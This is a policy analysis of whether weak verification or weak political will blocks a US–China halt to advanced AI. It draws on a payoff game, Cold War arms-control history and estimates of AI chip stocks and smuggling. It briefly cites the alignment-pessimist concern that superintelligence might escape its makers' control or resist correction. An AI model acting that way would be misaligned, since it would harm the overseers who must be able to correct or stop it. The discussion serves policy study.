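# Verification or political will: what stands in the way of a US–China halt to advanced AI

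## What a halt would require and what it means for a constraint to bind

A halt to advanced AI would be an agreement between states to stop building AI systems more capable than today's. Proposals usually start with the United States and China because their companies build the most capable systems. Many people who want a halt are alignment pessimists, who expect that making superhuman AI safe is very hard or that nobody will manage it in time. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, because humans might be unable to correct or stop it.

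The United States and China have agreed to talk about superintelligence, but they have not agreed to refrain from building it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between them would meet by November. Alignment pessimists offer two explanations for why the countries have not gone further.

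Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, a US research nonprofit, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that human inspectors with broad access to AI companies could police limits using existing methods, so the rest depends on whether the two governments want a deal. They also describe the opposing view, that the main obstacle is the difficulty of catching cheats. On that view, neither state would accept inspection that leaked its trade secrets, the tools that could protect those secrets are still fragile, and a government bent on cheating could disguise forbidden computing jobs as permitted ones. If that view is right, a deal may have to wait years for engineers to solve these problems. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, made verification central to its June 2026 statement, writing that a pause would "require that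 each can verify that the others have actually stopped" (quoted in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank).

Both explanations can be true at once. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes a United States with no incentive to constrain its AI industry by international agreement and a China that cannot accept verification provisions. It suspects that durable rules may come only after a crisis. But easing a real obstacle may not make a halt more likely. If the US Senate would reject a halt however well inspectors could police it, a better method of counting chips would not help until enough senators changed their minds. The binding constraint is the obstacle whose easing would most raise the chance of a halt if everything else stayed the same. People deciding where to put their money or time need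 to know which obstacle that is.

### Halt, slowdown and verification

Much of the 2026 debate concerns a slowdown, often called "pacing", in which AI development continues under an agreed limit on how fast capabilities advance. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take pacing to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing more sharply from a pause, describing a pause as stopping progress and resuming it later, possibly from a worse position, and pacing as choosing a speed. Leicht adds that nobody has yet settled what pacing would involve in practice.

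Evidence about a slowdown needs adjusting before it is applied to a halt. A halt requires more political will because companies and governments give up all further capability gains while it lasts. It may be simpler to inspect in one respect, because any large training run aimed at a more capable model is a breach, whereas under a slowdown some such runs are legal and inspectors must judge whether a particular one goes too far. Choussat and Khoja's claim that the technical side is ready concerns a slowdown, though a halt could use the same inspectors.

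Verification means establishing from evidence whether a party is keeping its commitments. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, divide it into unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and espionage, which work without the other side's help, and cooperative methods, in which a state tries to prove its own compliance. Monitoring is the collection of the data on which verification rests, and enforcement is what the other parties do after they find a breach. For example, using a satellite to record unusual heat from a warehouse is monitoring. When analysts conclude that the warehouse holds undeclared chips and that the chips are training a model, they are verifying. If the rival government then cuts off exports or restarts its own program, that is enforcement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of an AI pause,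 notes that a 1989 US assessment of the START nuclear arms treaty similarly distinguished between collecting information, evaluating the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time.

No method of verification brings certainty, so verification is adequate when a government accepts the remaining risk of being cheated. In negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. War on the Rocks, a magazine on defense and strategy, calls each figure a political judgment about residual uncertainty. Better instruments reduce that uncertainty, but leaders still have to decide how much of it they will tolerate, which makes part of the verification problem a question of political will.

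### Why limits attach to chips

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) names three main drivers of AI progress: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, and it comes from specialized chips. Data and algorithms are information, so an engineer can copy a dataset to a drive, or memorize an algorithm and take it across a border. Harack and colleagues center their schemes on chips because physical objects are easier to place under verifiable controls.

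Chips also come from an unusually concentrated industry, and developers of advanced models gather them in large data centers that need a lot of power and cooling. Choussat and Khoja propose that auditors compare the leading manufacturers' production and sales records with the chips that each state declares, and use satellite images and electricity consumption as a further check. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith considers AI's dependence on this specific supply chain a significant source of leverage for anyone who wants to restrain AI. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

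Another advantage of compute is that it has a unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Researchers measure a training run by its total FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, performs about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A treaty can set a ceiling on that total. Inspectors who know how many chips a site holds and how long they ran can work out the largest run that could have taken place there.

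Inspectors cannot tell from a chip count whether the chips were used for training, which builds or changes a model, or for inference, which runs a finished one. In Gan's model, a developer divides its compute among serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety, all of which use the same chips. A halt would presumably let hospitals and banks keep using existing models, and alignment pessimists want safety research to continue, so most chips would stay switched on. Inspectors would therefore need to know what each large group of chips was being used for.

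A fixed limit on compute also becomes looser every year, because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of FLOP. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumptions that algorithmic progress will be fast and that developers will learn to spread training over many small sites with little loss. Some proposals therefore restrict research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* examines how states could check compliance with such restrictions, and notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier.

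### Whose will

Political will means that the people who can commit a state to an agreement are ready to accept its disadvantages. Asking who is willing to do what is more useful than treating political will as a single quantity that a country has or lacks, as commentators often do.

*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC from early October 2026, in which 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Respondents judged only the speed of development and did not have to give anything up, so the result is weak evidence of support for a halt.

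More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki among them, along with senior staff from Meta and Google DeepMind. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if that becomes necessary. They did not promise to stop developing AI, and a company that wants a common rule may still race until one exists.

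In the United States, a treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress would also have to pay for inspections and pass laws that bind private companies. A president could sign an agreement short of a treaty alone, but a successor could drop it just as easily. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, and it follows the Communist Party leadership.

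Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could start or block a halt more or less personally. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans must stay involved in major military decisions by AI, and that neither side explained how this would work. A joint declaration of that kind requires leaders to give up almost nothing. A halt would require them to restrain some of their most valuable companies and open sensitive sites to a rival, so their willingness to make the declaration is weak evidence that they would agree to a halt.

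Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks strategies by how much political will each requires and from whom. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows about ten years of safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Plan C relies on a leading company using its lead of two to nine months for safety work, and Plan D relies on a small team inside a company with little support from its leadership. However many companies were willing to follow Plan C, they could not carry out Plan A, because no company can commit China. Even Plan A is a slowdown rather than a halt as this report uses the terms, because developers still build much more capable systems, only later and more carefully.

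### Two test questions

One way to separate the two obstacles is to ask whether the US and Chinese governments would sign a halt if verification were perfect. Political will is the binding constraint if they would still refuse, and verification is the binding constraint if they would sign but have no means of checking each other's compliance.

Whether the United States and China would sign a halt depends on its terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. China might see a freeze at today's capabilities, with American companies ahead, as such a deal, and perfect verification would only make its second place more secure. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, describe verification in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* as a way to pursue shared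 commitments with more confidence that others are upholding them. Verification in this sense requires that both countries already share the commitments, or at least want them.

Specialists disagree about whether the two countries could verify a halt. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-center computations would be unverifiable if states tried to introduce them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Choussat and Khoja think verification is already possible, provided that foreign inspectors get inside the companies. They disagree less than it seems, because they assume different levels of willingness. Harack and colleagues assume that states will guard military and commercial secrets closely, so somebody must first design and install hardware that proves compliance without revealing anything else. A government frightened enough to let a rival's inspectors read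 its companies' internal messages can manage with much cruder tools. The amount of verification technology a halt needs therefore depends on how much the parties want one.

### A game with two states

A small game makes this dependence exact. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Two identical states consider a halt, and each values the possible outcomes as follows.

| Symbol | Outcome for a state | Value |
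|---|---|---|
| H | Both states halt | 6 |
| R | Both states race | 3 |
| L | It cheats and the rival never finds out | 10 |
| C | It cheats and the rival catches it | 2 |
| B | The rival cheats and it never finds out | −10 |

Take first a state that has signed and wonders whether to cheat. Let p be the chance that the rival would detect it. Compliance brings H. Cheating brings L with probability 1 − p and C with probability p. The state complies if H is at least (1 − p)L + pC, which rearranges to

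p ≥ (L − H) / (L − C).

With the values above this is (10 − 6) / (10 − 2), or 0.5. An even chance of detection is enough to deter.

Gan's published game contains the same condition. In it, a country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 from an open race, which is also what it gets if its rival catches it cheating. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is therefore (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. Gan points out that a country that cheated at that threshold would still succeed about 68% of the time. Deterrence works by making cheating worse than restraint on average, even if some attempts succeed.

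A state deciding whether to sign at all therefore has a different worry. It does not know its rival's payoffs. A rival that valued successful cheating at 20 instead of 10 would need a detection chance of about 0.78 before it complied, and at 0.5 it would cheat. Let m be the chance that a state ends up cheated without noticing. Signing brings H with probability 1 − m and B with probability m, and the state signs if (1 − m)H + mB is at least R. That gives

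m ≤ (H − R) / (H − B),

which is 3/16, or about 0.19. A government that puts the risk higher than this prefers the race, even though it would rather see both sides halt. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes the same point in words: restraint is rational only for a side that is confident enough that the other is also under constraint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) starts from a world with ample political will and still finds will insufficient, because a party may sign and then cheat.

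If the leaders' fear of the race changes while the inspectors and the chips stay the same, only R changes. The last column of the table below shows the detection chance that a state would demand if it thought its rival had an even chance of trying to cheat, which makes m equal to (1 − p)/2.

| Value of a mutual race (R) | Largest tolerable m | Detection chance demanded before signing |
|---|---|---|
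| 7 | none | no level is enough |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.1875 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

As R falls from 3 to 0, the tolerable risk doubles and a much weaker inspection system is enough. At R = 7, the leader prefers racing to a mutual halt, even with perfect verification (m = 0), because the halt offers only 6. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the US research organization RAND, reaches a similar result. In its model, countries tend to accelerate when they think the benefits of being first exceed the risks, and cooperation becomes more stable when they perceive greater downsides. The two countries can choose only between a baseline pace and a faster one, not a halt, because the model assumes that one of them will develop the technology.

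The two constraints can thus partly substitute for each other, since more fear of the race makes up for weaker verification, and better verification for a milder preference for a halt. This substitution is limited in both directions. No amount of verification helps once leaders prefer the race. At R = 0, a state would sign with a detection chance of 0.25, but deterring its rival from cheating still takes 0.5, so deterrence sets the requirement. If a caught cheater returns to a race that it also dreads, that threshold falls somewhat, to 4/11 (about 0.36) when C is −1. The threshold stays above zero as long as successful cheating is worth more than a halt.

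An alignment pessimist, who thinks superintelligence will probably escape its makers' control, would dispute that last assumption. To them L is worth less than 10, because a state that builds superintelligence in secret would die along with everyone else. In an example from Carlsmith, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Racing then lowers the risk by ten points if the rival is racing, but raises it by forty if the rival holds back. Each side wants to do whatever the other does, which makes this a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where cheating is the better choice whatever the other side does. With L below H, the deterrence threshold disappears, and verification only has to reassure each state that the other is holding back. Carlsmith also describes an actor who does not believe in the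 risk, and who would rush whatever others do and would not want a general slowdown. This is the leader with R at 7 in the table. Persuading a leader of the pessimists' view can therefore both lower R and remove the motive to cheat.

### What the game leaves out

The signing condition counts every outcome except undetected cheating as a successful halt. But a state that catches its rival cheating returns to the race, having lost some time. Accounting for this, with R = 3 and a 50% chance of detection, lowers the highest acceptable chance that the rival tries to cheat from 0.375 to about 0.32. This correction is small, but it would be larger if the lost time were decisive.

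Checking is free in the game, but in Gan's published model a country joins only if restraint is still better than racing after it has paid for monitoring. With Gan's illustrative numbers, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start. But Gan counts only resources and leaves out the security risk of openness. Inspectors who can confirm that a data center is training nothing forbidden may also learn where it is vulnerable or what the intelligence services use it for.

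Detection also has to come in time. In Gan's model, computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up with the frozen leader. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Detection that takes ten months would therefore come in time for a breach on the first day but too late for one a year later. In Gan's main example, cooperation can no longer be sustained after 18.9 months, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. A fixed p does not capture this, and a halt meant to last for decades would need verification that improved over time.

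The game treats each state as a single actor with fixed preferences. It leaves out the Senate, companies that lobby against the deal, successors who withdraw from it, and third countries that build what the two have renounced. It also does not guarantee that states will cooperate when they could. In Gan's version, the mutual race remains an equilibrium even when a pause would hold. The game takes p and R as separate inputs, though in practice each may affect the other. Leaders who fear the race pay for inspectors and let them in, and a scheme that visibly works may persuade a leader who had dismissed a halt as naive to consider one.

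The game also doesn't model time. Carlsmith thinks political will might change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world. The hardware that Harack and colleagues have in mind would take years to design and install, regardless of how willing governments were by then.

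## The nuclear test ban talks and the inspection treaties that followed

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than thirty years about how to check each other's nuclear weapons. Historians can now read many of the internal papers, which record what officials thought of the inspections their governments publicly accepted or refused. These papers are the best available evidence on whether inadequate verification or a lack of political will keeps rivals from limiting their most valued weapons.

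### The talks of 1958–1963

In 1958 the nuclear powers paused their tests, and a Conference of Experts met in Geneva to work out how states could police a permanent ban. According to Pierce Corden, an arms control specialist, the experts proposed monitoring radioactivity and placing seismometers, which record ground vibrations, in the states that joined. A test deep underground traps most of its radioactive debris, so distant observers have to rely on vibrations, which earthquakes also cause. Seismologists could not always tell tests from earthquakes, and further research showed that doing so was harder than the experts had expected.

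In 1959 scientists described a way of cheating, known as decoupling, that made a test ban even harder to verify. A state could muffle a bomb's seismic signal by exploding it inside a very large underground cavity. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) accepts that the effect was real but adds that its value to a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the project would leave. Opponents of a ban picked the assumptions that most favored the cheat, while supporters answered that the evasion would be difficult and that getting caught would have serious consequences.

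In 1962 the United States insisted on seismic stations inside the Soviet Union and on visits to the sites of suspicious events. The Soviet government accepted that visits could supply useful information but wanted them voluntary. It regarded mandatory inspection as espionage (Coe and Vaynman, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, 2019). A top secret paper written for the US arms control agency in 1963 acknowledged that access to Soviet territory might give American planners extra targets for a strike on Soviet forces. It also noted that Soviet leaders objected to any authority on their soil that they did not control.

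By early 1963 the two governments had narrowed the gap on inspections, with the Soviet Union offering three a year and the United States asking for seven, though they still disagreed about procedures and treaty language. An example with invented numbers shows how much difference the four extra inspections could have made. It assumes that seismometers recorded 100 unexplained events in the Soviet Union each year, that inspectors chose among them at random, and that they always recognized a test site when they reached one. If one of the 100 events was a secret test, three inspections would have a 3% chance of finding it and seven would have a 7% chance. If ten were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 27% with three inspections and 53% with seven. Seismology could not settle how many inspections were enough, because that also depended on what American officials feared.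 An official worried about a single hidden test needed far more than seven, while one worried only about a long series of tests might have settled for five.

The treaty the two sides signed later in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

There is a good case that verification was what failed. The treaty banned tests where each side could detect them from outside, and left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors. But exempting underground tests also let both governments keep developing weapons, so the treaty is equally consistent with two governments that gave up only the tests they could do without. What happened after the detection instruments improved is better evidence for deciding between these explanations.

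### Better seismometers, new objections

After 1963 the superpowers limited underground tests without ending them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the Nixon administration negotiated a treaty in 1974 that capped tests at 150 kilotons. President Carter tried and failed to get a full ban, partly because of strong opposition inside his administration. The Reagan administration rejected the 1974 treaty over verification, then began negotiating new verification procedures in 1987.

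By then seismologists could have verified a much lower limit on the size of tests. Von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987), in *Low Threshold Test Ban*, reported general agreement among experts that 25 to 30 well-placed stations in each country could identify even muffled explosions down to a few kilotons. In July 1986 the Soviet Union had let a private American group set up three manned stations around its main test site in Kazakhstan. As monitoring became easier, opponents of a ban put more weight on other arguments, such as the need to test weapons for reliability and safety. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, conclude from the negotiations of 1982–1990 that people who wanted testing to continue had misused technical doubts to delay further limits. Christopher Paine co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent sources. Still, the shift in arguments is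 hard to explain if poor seismology had been the main reason for opposing a ban.

In 1976, twenty years before the full test ban was agreed, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts. Its members spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later built into the treaty's monitoring system. Daley cites the group as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement. But the technical work did not bring about the agreement by itself. According to *Unfinished Business*, a history from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Russia, France and the United States suspended testing before the Geneva conference agreed to negotiate a ban. The experts' work probably shortened the negotiations, since diplomats began them in 1994 and had a treaty two years later.

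The US Senate nevertheless voted the treaty down in 1999. The Arms Control Association, a US group that supports the treaty, says monitoring has improved significantly since that vote. The United States has still not ratified it. Better instruments might have produced a broader ban in 1963, but by the 1980s verification was no longer the main obstacle in Washington.

### How the INF Treaty got its inspectors

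The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors counted the missiles and launchers at declared sites, watched their destruction and checked for new production. The Soviet government had refused to accept more than three inspections a year in the test ban talks, but the INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five.

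Both the inspection methods and the politics had changed. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded access to any missile-related site at any time. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not track them. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials came to dislike their own proposal once they imagined Soviet inspectors in American factories. Some called it the "Fruit Loops" plan because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA suggested dropping inspections altogether.

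One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which would remain legal. The two missiles had identical first stages, and inspectors who opened every canister would have learned the secrets of the legal missile. After the first round of talks broke down in late 1983, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory for ways to monitor factory exits. The eventual solution was an X-ray sensor at the gate that measured the second stage of each departing missile, so inspectors could tell the two types apart without opening the canister. The Soviet side stayed wary, and later complained that the device had captured images a few centimeters larger than the rules allowed.

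Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership had changed its mind about what it needed to hide. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff objected that inspections of conventional forces in Europe would expose the Soviet army's disorganization. The political members outvoted him. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that the old resistance to inspections had largely been an effort to hide weaknesses. By April 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing stricter inspections than the Americans wanted.

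Gorbachev might not have signed without the sensor. Coe and Vaynman think that agreement on safe inspection methods was critical, and note that the two sides were still haggling over inspections after they had settled the other terms. But political will had also changed, because by 1986 the political leaders had decided that the generals' secrets were not worth protecting, even though the secrets were no less revealing than before. Sandia's work mattered because it had started nearly three years before that decision and was far enough along to use when the leaders made it.

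The START treaty of 1991 let inspectors check long-range missiles and bombers. Under its last successor, New START, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other 18 times a year, and at a missile base inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Satellites and sensors kept improving over this period, so worsening technology cannot explain the decline. Some of it may reflect a shift to weapons that are harder to inspect, but the INF Treaty and New START covered missiles that inspectors already knew how to count.

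### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and ran an enormous secret program anyway. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, after discovering the program, mainly to protect its own research on defenses against biological weapons.

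Inspection was difficult because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley notes that talks on an inspection protocol also ran into disputes over business confidentiality, biodefense and export controls. Governments were willing to sign the ban but not to open their laboratories. A halt to advanced AI could end the same way if leaders found it much easier to make a public promise than to give access to data centers.

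### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman explain these refusals with a trade-off between transparency and security. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another may monitor it. As in the game in the previous section, a deal deters cheating only if the chance of detection is high enough, and that chance must be higher when the prize is bigger or can be reached faster. Coe and Vaynman add that inspection also changes who would win a conflict. The inspecting state could learn so much about its rival's defenses that it would prefer attacking or out-arming the rival to keeping the deal. For example, if deterrence requires a 60% chance of detection but inspection becomes unsafe above 40%, no level of inspection suits both states.

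After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, chiefly at presidential palaces and at the office that handled both weapons concealment and Saddam Hussein's personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, so he had reason to see inspections as a threat to his safety. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A state that keeps inspectors out of its data centers might likewise be protecting its intelligence services rather than hiding a forbidden training run.

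Coe and Vaynman also compare a failed 1964 proposal to freeze missile numbers with the SALT I agreement of 1972. The freeze needed inspectors, whereas satellites could check compliance with SALT I, partly because it limited silos and submarines rather than the missiles inside them. They credit the satellites for the agreement, but mention in their notes that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 the Soviets had largely caught up. Because satellites and parity arrived in the same few years, we cannot tell from this comparison which of them made the deal possible. China's position in AI today looks more like the Soviet position in 1964 than in 1972.

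In a second account, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe look at the technology itself. They ask how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how far armies and the wider economy have integrated it into their work. Inspectors need closer access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes many unrelated secrets when the technology is widely integrated. A uranium enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb, but it stands apart from most other military and industrial activity, so many states have let international inspectors in. Cyber weapons and drones are widely integrated and hard to tell from civilian technology, and states have struggled to limit them. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 weapons technologies and found only one agreement covering a technology with both problems, the Biological Weapons Convention.

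They expect military AI to fall into the same category and attempts to control it to fail. A halt would avoid part of the problem they describe, because it would stop both civilian and military development, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar idea for the 1930s, when governments could not limit tanks and military trucks without inspecting one another's industries. Banning all motor vehicles would have been easier to check, but it would have harmed the civilian economy too much. A halt to AI would likewise be easier to verify, but it would require a larger sacrifice and therefore more political will.

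### Who decides how much checking is enough

*The Politics of Verification* (Gallagher, 2003), a history of the test ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton, centers on domestic politics. Gallagher argues that the dominant assumptions about verification in US policy made lasting agreement harder. In her account, governments and factions build coalitions around a tolerable level of checking, and what that level should be remained unsettled after the Cold War ended.

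The US standard for effective verification did change, though no physical discovery required it to. During the Senate's review of the INF Treaty in 1988, the diplomat Paul Nitze defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the violator the benefit. When the Senate took up START a few years later, Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also detect marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

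Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult only because the trade-off is severe. If inspection revealed nothing except cheating, each state could accept whatever its rival's hawks demanded, and the hawks would have no objections left. This reply fits the test ban poorly, because American opponents found new objections as monitoring improved. It better fits the first round of INF talks, when officials in both capitals had real secrets to protect. Gallagher can explain why politicians dispute how much risk is acceptable, but the physics still determines how large the risk is.

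### How better monitoring can shrink the room for a deal

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, combines these accounts into a warning about AI. He imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a compute threshold and let each other monitor it. Neither side would have to stop, but each would get early warning of what the other is building.

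Even here, he argues, the problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying will restrict what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which renew the fear of spying. AI speeds up this cycle because the software that detects a forbidden run can also extract secrets from data that looks harmless. Chip outages might reveal how reliable a country's computing base is, and a series of compliance reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. A government also has to consider what its rival could learn from the stored records with future software, so it may refuse a better monitoring system after accepting a worse one.

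Daley's remedy is "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can confirm that monitors receive the answer to the compliance question and little else. The INF sensor is an early example. It shows that the cycle is not inevitable, because better equipment made that agreement easier by collecting less. But measuring one dimension of a missile is much simpler than checking what thousands of chips are doing, and Daley concedes that nobody knows whether filterability can work against a hostile government. He also proposes joint trials on the model of the Group of Scientific Experts, but in short cycles, because AI is developing too quickly for a twenty-year effort. Some propose placing foreign inspectors throughout AI companies instead, which would mean accepting much more exposure.

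### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A large data center, like a missile silo, is hard to hide. Like the Soviet factory, it can house both permitted and forbidden work on the same equipment. The lessons about secrets and inspection therefore apply fairly well to data centers.

Counting carries over to AI less well. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, calls it a category error to apply the logic of counting and capping weapons to a general-purpose technology like AI. That objection is weaker against limits on chips, which inspectors can count, than against limits on models. But developers can copy a finished model almost instantly, and Daley points out that a system that catches a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the result provides "information, not a warning". Missile inspectors did not face that problem, because a hidden missile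 could not be copied that way.

The hardest difference to overcome between nuclear arms control and an AI halt is how much a country could gain by cheating or being ahead. Neither superpower could expect a few extra missiles to end the contest, and some Cold War treaties rested on each side's acceptance that it would remain vulnerable. But a lead in AI might let one country dominate the other permanently. Daley thinks a leader who expected this would have no reason to join even a system of mutual warning. Verification, he writes, "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

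Coe and Vaynman's model seems to contradict him. In it, a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed whether a state was cheating and nothing else, however decisive the forbidden weapon. With perfect monitoring, the rival would see any cheating at once and respond as fast as it would have without a deal. Signing would therefore not put it at a military disadvantage, and both sides would save the expense of the race.

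That result depends on assumptions that AI may violate. In the model, arming only shifts power between the two states and wastes money, so agreeing not to arm always leaves them savings to share. But AI also promises new medicines and economic growth, which a halt would postpone. In the model, one side can also win the other's compliance with concessions, but it is hard to imagine what China could offer the United States in return for giving up permanent dominance. A country whose laboratories had been idle during a halt might also respond to cheating more slowly than one that had kept racing. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of zero weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because one hidden weapon matters more when nobody else has any. One secret advance during an AI halt could matter in the same way.

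If both governments shared the alignment pessimists' view of the prize, neither would be giving up a victory by halting, and the Cold War treaties would again be a better guide. Cold War leaders had a similar fear. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, published by Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that concern about catastrophe motivated their negotiators and expects that concern to fade the longer nuclear weapons go unused. The two superpowers signed the 1963 treaty less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and even then they could not agree on the number of inspections.

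## Counting AI chips and finding hidden data centers

Inspectors under the INF Treaty counted missiles at sites that each side had declared. A halt would similarly need to start with a list of how many AI chips each country has and where they are, and some way to tell whether the list is complete.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task into three jobs: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, ensuring that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that a government has not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that they focused mostly on policing known chips. But a government that hid enough chips could do the forbidden work on those instead.

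### Following chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to count because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, fewer than 20 plants fabricate leading AI chips. Inspectors at those plants could record every serial number and follow each chip through packaging, shipping and installation. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough to track new chips today, partly because nobody could build an advanced chip factory in secret and partly because the parties could stop production if tracking failed.

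Chips already sold are harder to count because nobody registered them centrally. The fullest public count is *AI Chip Owners*, from the research group Epoch AI. It starts with the revenue that Nvidia and other chip designers report, estimates how many chips of each type that revenue represents, and assigns them to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It gives totals in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

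Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's world total of 20.2 million chips, though the figure appears to be in H100-equivalents as of late 2025. Epoch AI could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

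In April 2026 Epoch AI cut its chip total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, after finding that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from its "Other" category. With that many chips, a company could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4 at the same time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Public accounting can therefore identify the big owners, but it is far too coarse to show that nobody is hiding a cluster.

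Customs records help show where chips went after they left the factory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs data can also expose smuggling when two countries' records of the same trade disagree. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such a mismatch suggests a route and a rough volume, but it does not show who bought the servers or which buildings they went to.

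Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly 300,000 of these appear in indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI scaled that figure up to allow for undetected smuggling, then combined the result with a separate estimate based on how many dealers sell banned chips in China and how large their orders are.

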